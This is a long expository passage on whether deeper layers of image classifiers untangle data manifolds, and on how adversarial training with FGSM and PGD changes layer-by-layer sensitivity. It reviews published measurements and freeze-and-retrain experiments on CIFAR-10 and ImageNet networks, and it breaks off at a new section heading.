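# Do deeper network layers linearise and disentangle data, and what does adversarial training change?

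## The hypothesis, its testable predictions and the comparison to make

A deep neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as input. An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs one score for each class. Each layer in between computes a vector of numbers, the activations of its neurons, which is that layer's representation of the image. In *Representation Learning*, a review of the field, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) describe deep learning as composing several non-linear transformations with the aim of producing more abstract and more useful representations.

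A long-standing geometric hypothesis holds that each layer of a trained network unfolds the data a little more, until classes and other properties of the input (such as the pose of a face or the direction of the light) are separated and a simple function can extract each of them. This is usually shortened to saying that deeper layers "linearise" and "disentangle" the data. Both words cover several properties, and a network can have some of them without the others. It is even less clear what to expect of networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs, because nothing in the hypothesis implies that such training should help or hinder the unfolding.

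### Manifolds and tangles

A greyscale image of 120 by 120 pixels is a point in a space of 14,400 dimensions, and nearly all points in that space look like static. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie close to manifolds, which are surfaces of far lower dimension. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012) state a version for classes, in which each natural class concentrates near its own low-dimensional region and regions of very low density separate the classes.

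The best-known picture of the idea comes from DiCarlo and Cox's *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007), a neuroscience paper on the primate visual system. As a face turns left and right and nods up and down, its image moves through pixel space, but two angles are enough to specify the image, so all the images of that face lie on a two-dimensional sheet. Changes of size, position and lighting add a few more dimensions. A second face has its own sheet. In pixel space the two sheets are like two pieces of paper crumpled into one ball. They never cross, so it is always possible to tell from an image whose face it is, but no flat cut separates them. DiCarlo and Cox call such manifolds tangled. They argue that everyday recognition is hard because the information is in a bad format, and rarely because it is missing.

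They test for a good format with a linear classifier, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of activations to give a yes or a no. One neuron could compute about that much. With collaborators, they had found that such a classifier could tell an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the highest stage of the monkey's recognition pathway, despite changes in the object's position and size. Non-linear classifiers did not do substantially better, and linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, an early visual area. These results are evidence for separability, but the article has much less evidence for flatness. The flat sheets in its figures come from 500 simulated neurons whose tuning the authors chose, and they say they did not yet know how to get such responses from real images.

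Their proposal about mechanism carries over to artificial networks. Under this proposal, each stage flattens its own input at a small scale, and the small flattenings add up to a global one, so no single stage has to solve the problem. If this is right, layer-by-layer measurements should show gradual progress.

In *Better Mixing*, Bengio and colleagues applied the idea to deep learning. They conjectured that deeper representations better disentangle the factors of variation behind the data, and that disentangling tends to unfold the manifolds and enlarge the share of the space that probable inputs occupy. They trained networks with two hidden layers, without labels, on MNIST handwritten digits and on faces. On digits, a linear classifier had an error rate of 8.34% with raw pixels alone, 1.97% with the first layer of one network added, and 1.73% with the second layer. On faces, the corresponding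 figures were 33.5%, 25.4% and 24.8%. These results support the hypothesis less than they seem to, because the classifier always kept the raw pixels and so had more inputs in the layer tests than in the pixel-only test. On faces, the gain from the second layer is also smaller than the spread of about 2.5 points that the paper reports. Their other evidence, images decoded from points midway between two representations, concerns flatness.

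### Four claims in one phrase

"Disentangled" alone has many definitions, as *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (2022) notes before it adds another, in which disentangling means learning local coordinate systems for the data manifold. Some notation helps to keep the claims apart. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, cut a network f in two after layer i:

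$$f(x) = g_i(h_i(x)).$$

The front part h_i maps the input to the representation at layer i, and the rear part g_i maps that representation to the output. At i = 0, the front part does nothing and the rear part is the whole network. As i grows, layers move from the rear part to the front part. A claim about depth is a claim about how some property of h_i, g_i, or the set of points h_i(x) changes with i.

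Linear separability is the easiest to test. For each class, there should be weights w and a threshold b such that w·h_i(x) > b for all inputs in that class and no others. If we fit a separate linear classifier to each layer, the error on new inputs should fall as i grows.

Flatness concerns one manifold at a time. A manifold is flat if it lies close to a linear subspace with no more dimensions than the manifold itself. A looser definition requires only that it lie close to a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Ozair and Bengio (2014) use the looser definition in *Deep Directed Generative Autoencoders*. If the hypothesis holds, points on the line segment between two representations of the same class should lie closer to that class's manifold in deeper layers. Ozair and Bengio also note that in earlier experiments on digits, the manifolds of two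 classes moved closer together in representation space but became easier to separate. The distance between classes is therefore a poor measure of how flat or how separable their manifolds are.

The straightness prediction concerns the path that a representation traces as an object rotates or a video plays. This path should turn less from one step to the next in deeper layers. Successive views of a moving object are informative because, as DiCarlo and Cox point out, they trace out the degrees of freedom of its manifold. But the straightness of a path doesn't show whether the surface containing it is flat, since a straight line can run along the side of a cylinder and a winding path can stay within a plane.

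The remaining claim, local linearity, is about the map and not the data. The Jacobian of h_i at x, written J(x), is the matrix of all first derivatives of h_i there. It gives the response to very small changes:

$$h_i(x+\delta) \approx h_i(x) + J(x)\,\delta.$$

A map is locally linear near x if the gap between the two sides stays small for every δ up to a stated size. As a claim about depth, local linearity predicts a small gap however many layers the front part contains. Untangling does not require this, and it requires the front part to be nonlinear on the large scale, because a linear front part followed by a linear classifier is only another linear classifier on the pixels. The front part can still be almost linear around each input while bending between distant ones. In the usual design, the last layer before the class scores is exactly linear whether or not the network is trained, so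 a gap in the rear part that shrinks towards the output proves little.

### Two circles

A small example shows how far these properties can come apart. One class is the circle of radius 1 around the origin of the plane, the other the circle of radius 2. No straight line separates them, because any half-plane that contains the whole outer circle contains the inner one too. Now let a "layer" add a third coordinate:

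$$\varphi(x,y) = (x,\; y,\; x^2+y^2).$$

The map φ lifts the inner circle to height 1 and the outer circle to height 4, so the horizontal plane at height 2.5 separates them perfectly. Each class is still a circle with the same radius as before. On the inner circle, the midpoint between the opposite points (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 1), which is one radius away from the nearest point in the class. A point moving round either circle in twelve equal steps changes direction by 30 degrees at each step, both before and after the map. The map therefore makes the classes linearly separable without changing their flatness or straightness. *Toward a Geometric Theory of Manifold Untangling* (2023) distinguishes two strategies for untangling, global embedding and local flattening, and φ uses only global embedding.

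Other maps would separate the circles equally well. Keeping only x² + y² collapses each circle to a single number. Polar coordinates (angle and radius) turn each circle into a straight segment and keep the angle readable, but they cut the circle, so two neighbouring points on either side of the cut land at opposite ends of the segment. No continuous map can unroll a whole circle into a segment without merging some points.

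The maps differ in how they respond to small changes. The Jacobian of φ is

$$J(x,y) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2x & 2y \end{pmatrix}.$$

A short step of length s along either circle moves φ by s. A step of the same length outward moves it by s√(1+4r²), which is about 2.2s on the inner circle and 4.1s on the outer. The Jacobian's prediction is off by exactly the squared length of the step, or 0.01 for a step of 0.1. If the map keeps only x² + y², its response to a step along the circle is zero to first order. With polar coordinates instead, this response is s on the inner circle and s/2 on the outer, away from the cut.

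The untangling hypothesis alone therefore makes no single prediction about sensitivity. DiCarlo and Cox illustrate this with two simulated populations of neurons, both of which untangle identity. In one, every neuron ignores pose completely, so each face collapses to a point. In the other, the neurons tolerate changes of pose only to a degree, so each face becomes a flat sheet from which pose can still be read. DiCarlo and Cox prefer the flat sheet because an animal also needs to know where an object is and how it is turned. In their review, Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish invariant features, which discard information, from disentangled ones, which keep it in separate places. They recommend disentangling as many factors as possible, since it is often hard to know in advance which ones a task will need.

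The experiments in *Better Mixing* fit this reading. The paper reports signs of unfolding in both contractive autoencoders and deep belief networks, although only the autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the squared entries of their Jacobian, which pushes sensitivity down. Sensitivity should fall with depth if classes collapse, while a rise is compatible with manifolds that spread out to fill more of the space. A measurement of sensitivity can count for or against the hypothesis only if it specifies which input changes it tracks.

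### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, in a direction chosen to do the most damage, so that the network misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that making them takes little computation. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack budget ε is measured here in the maximum norm, so no pixel may change by more than ε. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of digit images altered with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

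They attributed the weakness to local linearity. If a weighted sum runs over n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, changing each pixel by ε can shift the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε is tiny. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the premise, finding significant non-linearity even within small perturbations, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Local linearity therefore has to be tested directly rather than inferred from the success of linear attacks.

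Adversarial training puts such examples into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y the correct label and L the loss. The inner problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to make that worst loss small. With ε = 0 this is ordinary training. In practice, one attacks each batch of images, then takes a normal training step on the attacked versions.

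For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step and corrects it each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back into the permitted box around the original image whenever a step lands outside it. The search starts from a random point in the box. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and took seven steps of size 2.

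PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Restarting the search from 100,000 random points for single images gave final losses that lay close together. This makes much better gradient-based attacks unlikely, though isolated ones may exist. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on the one-step attack overfitted to it and showed no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD gives only partial protection. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

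The min-max objective refers only to the loss at the output. By the chain rule the Jacobian of the whole network is a product,

$$J_f(x) = J_{g_i}(h_i(x))\, J_{h_i}(x),$$

and training can make the product small in several ways. The front part can damp the perturbation, the rear part can disregard it, or the front part can steer it into directions to which the rear part hardly responds. Kumari and colleagues make the same point with upper bounds on sensitivity: two robust parts guarantee a robust whole, but a robust whole does not guarantee robust parts. So the objective leaves open at which depth a network deals with the attack.

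### A fair comparison

Testing what adversarial training changes requires a standard network and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture and data. Published robust networks are often wider than standard ones, because resisting attacks takes capacity. Goodfellow and colleagues increased the units per layer from 240 to 1,600 for adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues made the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider. The smallest networks they trained against PGD on digits gave every image the same label. Comparing a wider robust network with a standard one would mix the effects of width and training method.

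The comparison should also include an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) showed in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that random networks in what they call the chaotic phase compute functions whose global curvature grows exponentially with depth. A trend across layers can therefore come from the architecture alone. One way to control for this is to plot a network's layer sensitivities after training beside those at initialisation, as *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does for several networks.

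Each kind of network needs several training runs from different random seeds. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained one model five times, four runs ended at 0.77% test error and one at 0.83%. With a single run per method, a difference of that size between two methods could come from the random seed alone. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) averages its layer-by-layer scores on digits over four runs.

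The comparison must also be between corresponding layers. If two networks share an architecture, layer 5 of one can be compared directly with layer 5 of the other, provided both are measured before the non-linearity or both after it. Kumari and colleagues sample layers at even intervals and stop just before the class scores, which also allows a rough comparison between networks of different depth.

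The comparison must state the perturbation budget together with its norm, its pixel scale and the attack used in training. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 on digits and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Both networks count as adversarially trained, although the first budget is almost ten times the second.

Accuracy on unaltered images is the hardest condition to equalise. In experiments by Kumari and colleagues, the standard and adversarially trained networks reached 99.17% and 98.4% on MNIST, 95.01% and 87.25% on CIFAR-10, and 78.07% and 60.38% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. If classes are less separable in the deep layers of the robust CIFAR-100 network, the reason may be that it is a worse classifier. Stopping the standard network's training early or lowering the perturbation budget can make the accuracies match, but the two networks then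 differ in length of training or in robustness. In many comparisons, researchers will have to accept the accuracy gap and report it.

A copy of the network trained on random noise of the same size as the attack is another control that is easy to add and usually useful. It helps separate the effect of worst-case perturbations from that of perturbations in general. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two such networks, which still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for their adversarially trained network.

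| Question | Measure at layer i | Prediction as i grows |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear function tell the classes apart? | Error of a linear classifier on h_i(x), for new inputs | Falls |
| Is each class manifold flat? | Distance from the manifold of points between two of its members | Falls |
| Do gradual changes trace straight paths? | Angle between successive steps of h_i(x) | Falls |
| Does the front part respond linearly to small changes? | Gap between the actual change and the Jacobian's prediction | Stays small, if local linearity holds; untangling does not require it |
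| How strongly does the representation respond to a small change? | Size of the change in h_i(x) relative to the size of h_i(x) | None from the hypothesis alone |

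## Measuring how far an input change has grown by each layer

The distance between a layer's representations of an image x and a slightly altered copy x + δ shows how much the change has grown or shrunk by that layer. Measuring this distance is the most direct way to look for the effects of adversarial training, because an attack works by turning a small δ into a large change at the output. The untangling hypothesis alone implies nothing about this distance.

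### Jacobian norms and Lipschitz estimates

For very small changes the Jacobian J(x) of the front part holds the whole answer, but it is a huge matrix, so researchers usually reduce it to one number. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which J(x) stretches any direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) show in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, the Frobenius norm has a simple meaning. If δ is Gaussian noise with variance s² in every pixel, then

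$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2 = s^2\,\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

The Frobenius norm describes the average response to random noise, and the spectral norm describes the worst case. If a Jacobian stretches one direction by 10 and flattens all others to zero, both norms equal 10. If it instead stretches a hundred perpendicular directions by 10, the spectral norm is still 10 but the Frobenius norm is 100.

Both norms depend on the point x. Novak and colleagues moved a trained digit classifier's input along an ellipse in pixel space that passes through three training images. The Jacobian norm of the whole network was much lower near the images than between them. Averaging over arbitrary points in pixel space would therefore overstate the sensitivity at real images.

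A local Lipschitz estimate covers changes of finite size, and is the largest value of ‖h_i(x+δ) − h_i(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ over all δ up to a chosen size. Finding the exact maximum is rarely feasible in a large network, but an attack gives a lower bound. In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) used five gradient steps to search for the δ that moves the output most, and called the ratio it gives the susceptibility ratio. The main test case was ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position in the image) with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. When the network was trained on Food-101, a set of food photographs, the difference between clean and attacked images grew about 747-fold from input to output, or about 1.44-fold per layer on average. The ratio hardly changed when Kent varied the size of the perturbation by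 three orders of magnitude.

### Why raw sizes mislead

Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU non-linearity, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so ReLU(10u) = 10·ReLU(u). If we multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network's output stays the same for every input, but the Jacobian norms and the Lipschitz estimate at the first of the two layers become ten times as large. Repeating this at other layers can give the raw profile almost any shape. The output has a similar problem, because doubling the last layer's weights and biases would raise Kent's 747 to about 1,500 without changing any image's predicted class.

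Dividing by the size of the representation removes this freedom. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, define the perturbation-to-signal ratio at layer i as

$$\mathrm{PSR}_i = \frac{\|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\|_p}{\|h_i(x)\|_p},$$

where p is the choice of norm. Their plots use p = 2, the ordinary Euclidean length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, take the same kind of ratio separately for each channel, meaning the outputs of one filter at all positions in the image. Their sensitivity ratio for channel m of layer i, averaged over N images, is

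$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\|h_i^m(x_n) - h_i^m(x_n')\|_1}{\|h_i^m(x_n)\|_1},$$

with x′ the attacked image and the 1-norm the sum of absolute values. They also use a raw version, which they call neuron sensitivity. It is the mean absolute change per activation, and it serves to pick out the most sensitive channels in each layer. That choice is open to the rescaling objection, since multiplying one channel by 10 could move it to the top of the list.

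Relative measures also have weaknesses. The per-channel ratio becomes very large when a channel is nearly inactive on the clean image. If its activations sum to 0.01 and the attack changes them by 0.2, the ratio is 20, however little the channel contributes to the layer. The whole-layer ratio avoids this problem but depends on the choice of origin. Adding the same constant vector to every representation can increase the denominator, lowering the ratio, even though the distances between images stay the same and the next layer can subtract the constant through its biases.

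The ratio also has an upper limit of about 2 if the attacked representation is about as long as the clean one, because the difference between two vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths (the triangle inequality). Once an attack has made a representation almost unrelated to the clean one, a stronger attack can raise the ratio only a little.

*Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) keeps both the overall size of a layer's sensitivity and its directions, but measures them separately. The method averages the matrix JᵀJ over many images, restricted to a chosen set of input directions. The trace of this matrix, divided by the number of directions, is called the gain. The matrix divided by its trace is called the shape, and it shows how the sensitivity is distributed among the directions. Rescaling a whole layer changes the gain but not the shape. The paper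 tests these measures by matching layers between independently trained copies of a small convolutional network with eight layers, where guessing would be right one time in eight. With 768 random directions, the full matrix identified the correct layer 85.1% of the time and the shape alone 55.7%. A layer's arbitrary units thus seem to come out much the same each time the training recipe is repeated, which makes raw comparisons between runs of one recipe more useful than the algebra suggests. This evidence does not cover comparisons between ordinary and adversarial training, where the recipe itself differs.

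### The direction of the change

Normalising does not settle which δ to use, and the answer can depend on that more than on the network. Take a single linear layer that doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth:

$$h(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} x, \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad h(x) = (2,\; 0.1).$$

Whether the layer amplifies or shrinks a change, relative to the length of the vector being changed, depends on the change's direction. The input has length 1.414 and its representation has length 2.002. A change of 0.1 along the first axis is 7.1% of the input's length. It becomes a change of 0.2, or 10.0% of the representation's length, so its relative size grows about 1.4-fold. The same change along the second axis becomes 0.01, or 0.5% of the representation's length, so its relative size shrinks to about 0.07 times its original value. For a change of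 length 0.1 in a random direction, the root-mean-square relative size stays at 7.1%.

In pixel space the gap between random and chosen directions is wider. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so random noise puts on average only 1/3,072 of its squared length, or about 1/55 of its length, into any one direction. A test with random noise could therefore barely detect a direction that the network amplifies greatly. An attack searches for such directions, but only for those that raise the loss at the output. Another δ might change layer 5 much more and then be cancelled by later layers, so the adversarial profile is not an upper bound on the change at layer 5.

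An attack is also specific to the network it targets. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) swapped adversarial images between networks. A standard network classified none of the images crafted against it correctly, but it classified 79% correctly when the images were crafted against an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. If each network is attacked separately, their layer-by-layer growth profiles differ both because the networks differ and because the input changes do. Separate attacks are the right way to test how each network responds to its worst case, but comparing the functions the networks compute also requires giving both networks the same perturbations.

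Natural changes, such as a small shift or rotation of the object, follow the data manifold, and a representation from which pose can be read has to respond to them. A full comparison would therefore plot three curves for each network, for random, adversarial and natural changes of equal length. Existing comparisons of standard and adversarially trained networks mainly use adversarial changes, with some tests on noise. A lower curve in those tests could mean that the network responds less to all small changes, or only to harmful ones.

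### Growth in untrained networks

In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) asked what happens to a curve in input space, for example an arc between two digit images, as it passes through a network with random weights. They measured its arc length, the sum of the lengths of its infinitesimal steps. Their networks have k neurons per layer, weights with variance σ_w²/k and biases with variance σ_b². For ReLU networks, and for curves that are not straight lines, they proved that the expected length at layer d satisfies

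$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell_d\,\big] \;\ge\; O\!\left(\frac{\sigma_w \sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+1}}\right)^{\! d} \ell_0 ,$$

where ℓ_0 is the length of the input curve. Depth is in the exponent and width only in the base, so length can grow exponentially with depth. They saw similar growth in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, except at pooling layers, which merge neighbouring activations and shortened the curve.

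Whether the length grows, and how fast, depends on σ_w. The O in the bound leaves a constant in the base unspecified, but for very small steps the growth can be calculated directly. A random weight vector is as likely to be w as −w, so on average half of a layer's neurons are active, and they carry half of the squared change. The expected squared length of a small step is therefore multiplied by σ_w²/2 at each layer. Steps grow if σ_w² is above 2 and shrink if it is below. A common initialisation for ReLU networks sets σ_w² to 2, which keeps the root-mean-square length of a small step the same at every depth.

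By the same argument, the expected squared length of the representation itself is also multiplied by σ_w²/2 per layer when there are no biases. In a wide random ReLU network the two factors cancel, so relative sensitivity to very small changes stays constant with depth for any σ_w. With random biases, relative sensitivity falls, because the biases add to the representation but not to the change in it. Any exponential growth in the raw length of the change therefore comes entirely from the growing scale of the representation.

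Raghu and colleagues have a second bound for hard tanh, a saturating non-linearity that clips every activation to the range from −1 to 1. In a wide network without biases, the bound's base is about √σ_w, again up to a constant. Because clipping limits the size of the representation, the curve has to fold back and forth as it lengthens, and here its length does grow relative to the signal. Poole and colleagues had described this chaotic phase in terms of curvature.

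Kent's measurements on untrained convolutional networks are consistent with a baseline that depends on architecture. With 32 channels per layer and random noise as input, the susceptibility ratio rose from 0.75 with 2 layers to 2.8 with 8, 15.5 with 16 and 109 with 32, then fell slightly to 96 with 64. Depth made little difference in trained ResNets, where the ratio was 781 with 18 layers and 847 with 152.

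### Profiles under attack

The fullest published numbers come from Zhang and colleagues. They trained two copies of VGG-16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers and a classifier, on CIFAR-10. One saw clean images only. The other saw clean and PGD-attacked images in equal parts, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The standard network classified 91.1% of clean test images correctly and 0.1% under attack at that budget; the adversarially trained network managed 85.1% and 37.2%. Their sensitivity ratios for the last four convolutional layers, before the non-linearity, are these:

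| Layer | Standard, ε = 1 | Adversarially trained, ε = 1 | Standard, ε = 8 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| conv11 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 0.62 |
| conv12 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| conv13 | 1.08 | 0.11 | 1.88 | 0.66 |

At ε = 1 the ratio is five to ten times as large in the standard network as in the adversarially trained one, and at ε = 8 it is about two to three times as large. Zhang and colleagues write that the ratio accelerates faster in the standard network, but from conv10 to conv12 it grows less there than in the adversarially trained network, by a factor of 1.8 versus about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 1.3 versus 2.1 at ε = 8. The ratio fits their description only at the last step, where it rises in the standard network and falls in the adversarially trained one. Both networks receive input changes of about the same relative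 size, so most of the gap must have opened before conv10.

In the two columns for the standard network, raising the budget eightfold raises the conv13 ratio only from 1.08 to 1.88. A simple reading is that the ratio has little room to grow below its ceiling of 2, though Zhang and colleagues take the flattening as a sign that the intermediate layers remove noise. In the adversarially trained network, the ratios at conv10 and conv13 rise six- to sevenfold over the same range. This is nearly proportional, as expected if the network responds linearly near the input. The comparison at small budgets is therefore more informative, and the usual choice of ε = 8 understates the difference between the networks.

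Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ReLU layers amplify the error and convolutions reduce it, because the ratios jump after the ReLU. In the standard network at ε = 2, the ratio rises from 1.09 at conv12 to 20.60 at the ReLU that follows. This looks like an artefact, since a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. It can, however, shrink a channel's activations on the clean image to almost nothing, which makes the ratio's denominator tiny. The ratios measured before the ReLU are safer to interpret.

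They also repeated the test with Gaussian noise from a standard benchmark of corrupted images. The standard network's ratio rose layer by layer under attack, but under noise it peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then began to climb again. Early layers therefore amplify random noise and the next layers partly remove it, whereas a change the attack has fitted to the network keeps growing. The adversarially trained network absorbed both kinds of change better. At the highest noise level, its accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 39.9% for the standard network.

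Bakiskan and colleagues tracked the whole-layer ratio through convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8. They plotted it in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which equal steps mean equal factors. The gap between the standard and the adversarially trained network widened rapidly over the early layers and more slowly over the later ones. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who had already found a gap by conv10. The two studies differ in the late layers, where the gap in Zhang and colleagues' VGG-16 narrows before it widens again.

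Cianfarani and colleagues seem to contradict both on the early layers. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of representations of the same images. Let X hold the clean representations at some layer, with one row per image and one column per neuron, let Y hold the attacked ones, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

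The score is 1 if the two sets agree up to a rotation and a common scale, and near 0 if unrelated. They computed it for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, and for ResNet-50 on Imagenette and Imagewoof, two ten-class subsets of the ImageNet photograph collection, with a budget of 4. In standard networks, the similarity fell to near zero by the last layer, but at the front of the network, up to a third of the layers hardly changed. In adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. They conclude that early layers are robust to attacks even in standard networks.

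Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They sampled activations at random positions in 1,000 images after each of four blocks of a ResNet-50 and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. In the standard network, activations from clean and attacked images already formed visibly different distributions after the first block and had almost no overlap after the fourth. In the adversarially trained network, the distributions nearly coincided.

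Much of this conflict probably comes from the measures. CKA barely changes when a perturbation is small. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the clean representations and its covariance is r² times theirs, then CKA = 1/(1 + r²). When r grows fivefold, from 0.03 to 0.15, CKA drops only from 0.999 to 0.978, which is hard to see on a plot from 0 to 1. The same growth would look steep if the perturbation's relative size were plotted on a logarithmic scale. t-SNE can exaggerate small changes, because distances on its maps have no fixed meaning and a small but consistent shift can separate two clouds of points. Early layers of a standard network can therefore amplify a perturbation several times while it stays small compared with the differences between images.

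In every study, adversarial training lowers the curve. It also clearly changes the slope in the early layers, but its effect on the slope in the late layers is uncertain. It does not turn growth into decay, since even the robust VGG-16 amplifies attacks from conv10 to conv12. All four studies used convolutional networks. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani extend their gain-and-shape analysis to small vision transformers, which process images as sets of patches, and to ResNet-18s with ordinary and three kinds of adversarial training. They report dissociations between standard and robust training, but their framework compares networks by the directions to which they respond and does not track how an attack grows layer by layer.

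### Which layers carry the robustness

A profile shows where the gap opens, but not whether the layers at that point are responsible for the robustness of the whole. To test this, Bakiskan and colleagues split a trained network at some layer, froze one side, reset the other side to random weights and trained it again. They did this for every layer of a ResNet and a VGG on CIFAR-10 and tested each result with a 100-step PGD attack. Their fully adversarially trained ResNet classified 48.4% of attacked images correctly, and the standard one 0%. The hybrids came out as follows for three positions of the split:

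| Frozen part | Retrained part | Split after 5 convolutional layers | After 9 | After 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, adversarially trained | Late, ordinary training | 1.4% | 12.5% | 29.3% |
| Late, standard | Early, adversarial training | 13.6% | 29.8% | 45.8% |
| Early, standard | Late, adversarial training | 43.1% | 17.5% | Fails to train |
| Late, adversarially trained | Early, ordinary training | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

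The bottom row is the strongest evidence that robustness depends on the early layers, because robust late layers add none when the early layers had ordinary training. In the second row, 13 early layers trained against attacks give nearly full robustness even though all the later layers come from a standard network. Resetting and retraining one layer at a time also supports this. Accuracy under attack fell to 14.1% when only the first convolutional layer of the robust ResNet was retrained with ordinary training, and to 39.2% when only the last was. With adversarial retraining of the same single layers, it was 48.1% and 46.8%, so resetting a layer did little harm in itself.

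The first and second rows both describe networks with early layers trained against attacks and late layers trained on clean images, but the order of training differs. At the last split, the network reaches 45.8% when the late layers are trained first and 29.3% when the early layers are. Early layers trained against attacks with the late part already fixed can learn to protect that particular late part, whereas late layers trained afterwards on clean images are free to pick up whatever fragile information still gets through. Robust early layers therefore do not guarantee a robust network. In the third row, a ResNet whose first five layers come from a standard network still reaches 43.1% after adversarial training of the rest, so adversarial training of those five layers is not essential. The VGG tolerated fewer standard layers. With two frozen it reached 33.5%, compared with 42.5% for the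 fully adversarially trained VGG. With three it reached 22.7%, and with four it failed to train.

Bakiskan and colleagues base much of their argument on loss rather than accuracy. As the number of frozen robust layers in the first row grows from zero to five, the loss under attack falls exponentially from 38.1 to 19.8. They argue that accuracy misses this early progress because it stays at zero until the network's false confidence has dropped far enough. That is true, but the loss depends on the scale of the network's scores. For a confident mistake, it roughly equals the gap between the scores of the wrong and the right class, so halving the last layer's weights would roughly halve the loss without correcting any predictions. Measured by accuracy, most of the gain in that row comes from the later layers. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences between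 neighbouring splits mean little.

Siddiqui and Breuel had used a similar method a year earlier on VGG and ResNet models, dividing each into six modules. On CIFAR-10, they found that ordinary retraining of the first two modules destroyed an adversarially trained network's robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. When they tested ResNet-18 layer by layer, the gains from adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers, and the largest single gain came at the first. They conclude that adversarial retraining of the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. "Necessary" is too strong for Bakiskan's ResNet with five standard layers, and the claim of sufficiency fails in Siddiqui and Breuel's own larger experiment on ImageNet, where the middle modules also played a dominant part. That experiment covered only one architecture and used a one-step form of adversarial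 training that needs less computation.

The early-layer account is hardest to reconcile with a result from Zhang and colleagues. They froze the first seven convolutional layers of a standard VGG-16 and fine-tuned the other six on attacked images, with an extra loss term that penalised changes in the most sensitive channels. Sensitivity dropped in the tuned layers and stayed high in the frozen ones, yet the network classified 39.6% of images correctly under a 10-step PGD attack, slightly more than the 37.4% of their fully adversarially trained network. In Bakiskan and colleagues' split experiments, a VGG with four or more standard layers frozen could not learn at all. One difference is that Bakiskan and colleagues started the late layers from random weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned trained ones. The failure may therefore reflect the difficulty of training rather than a limit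 on what late layers can do. Until someone runs both procedures on one network with one attack, we can't safely conclude that adversarial training has to put much of the protection into early layers, only that it ordinarily does.

### Less specialised layers

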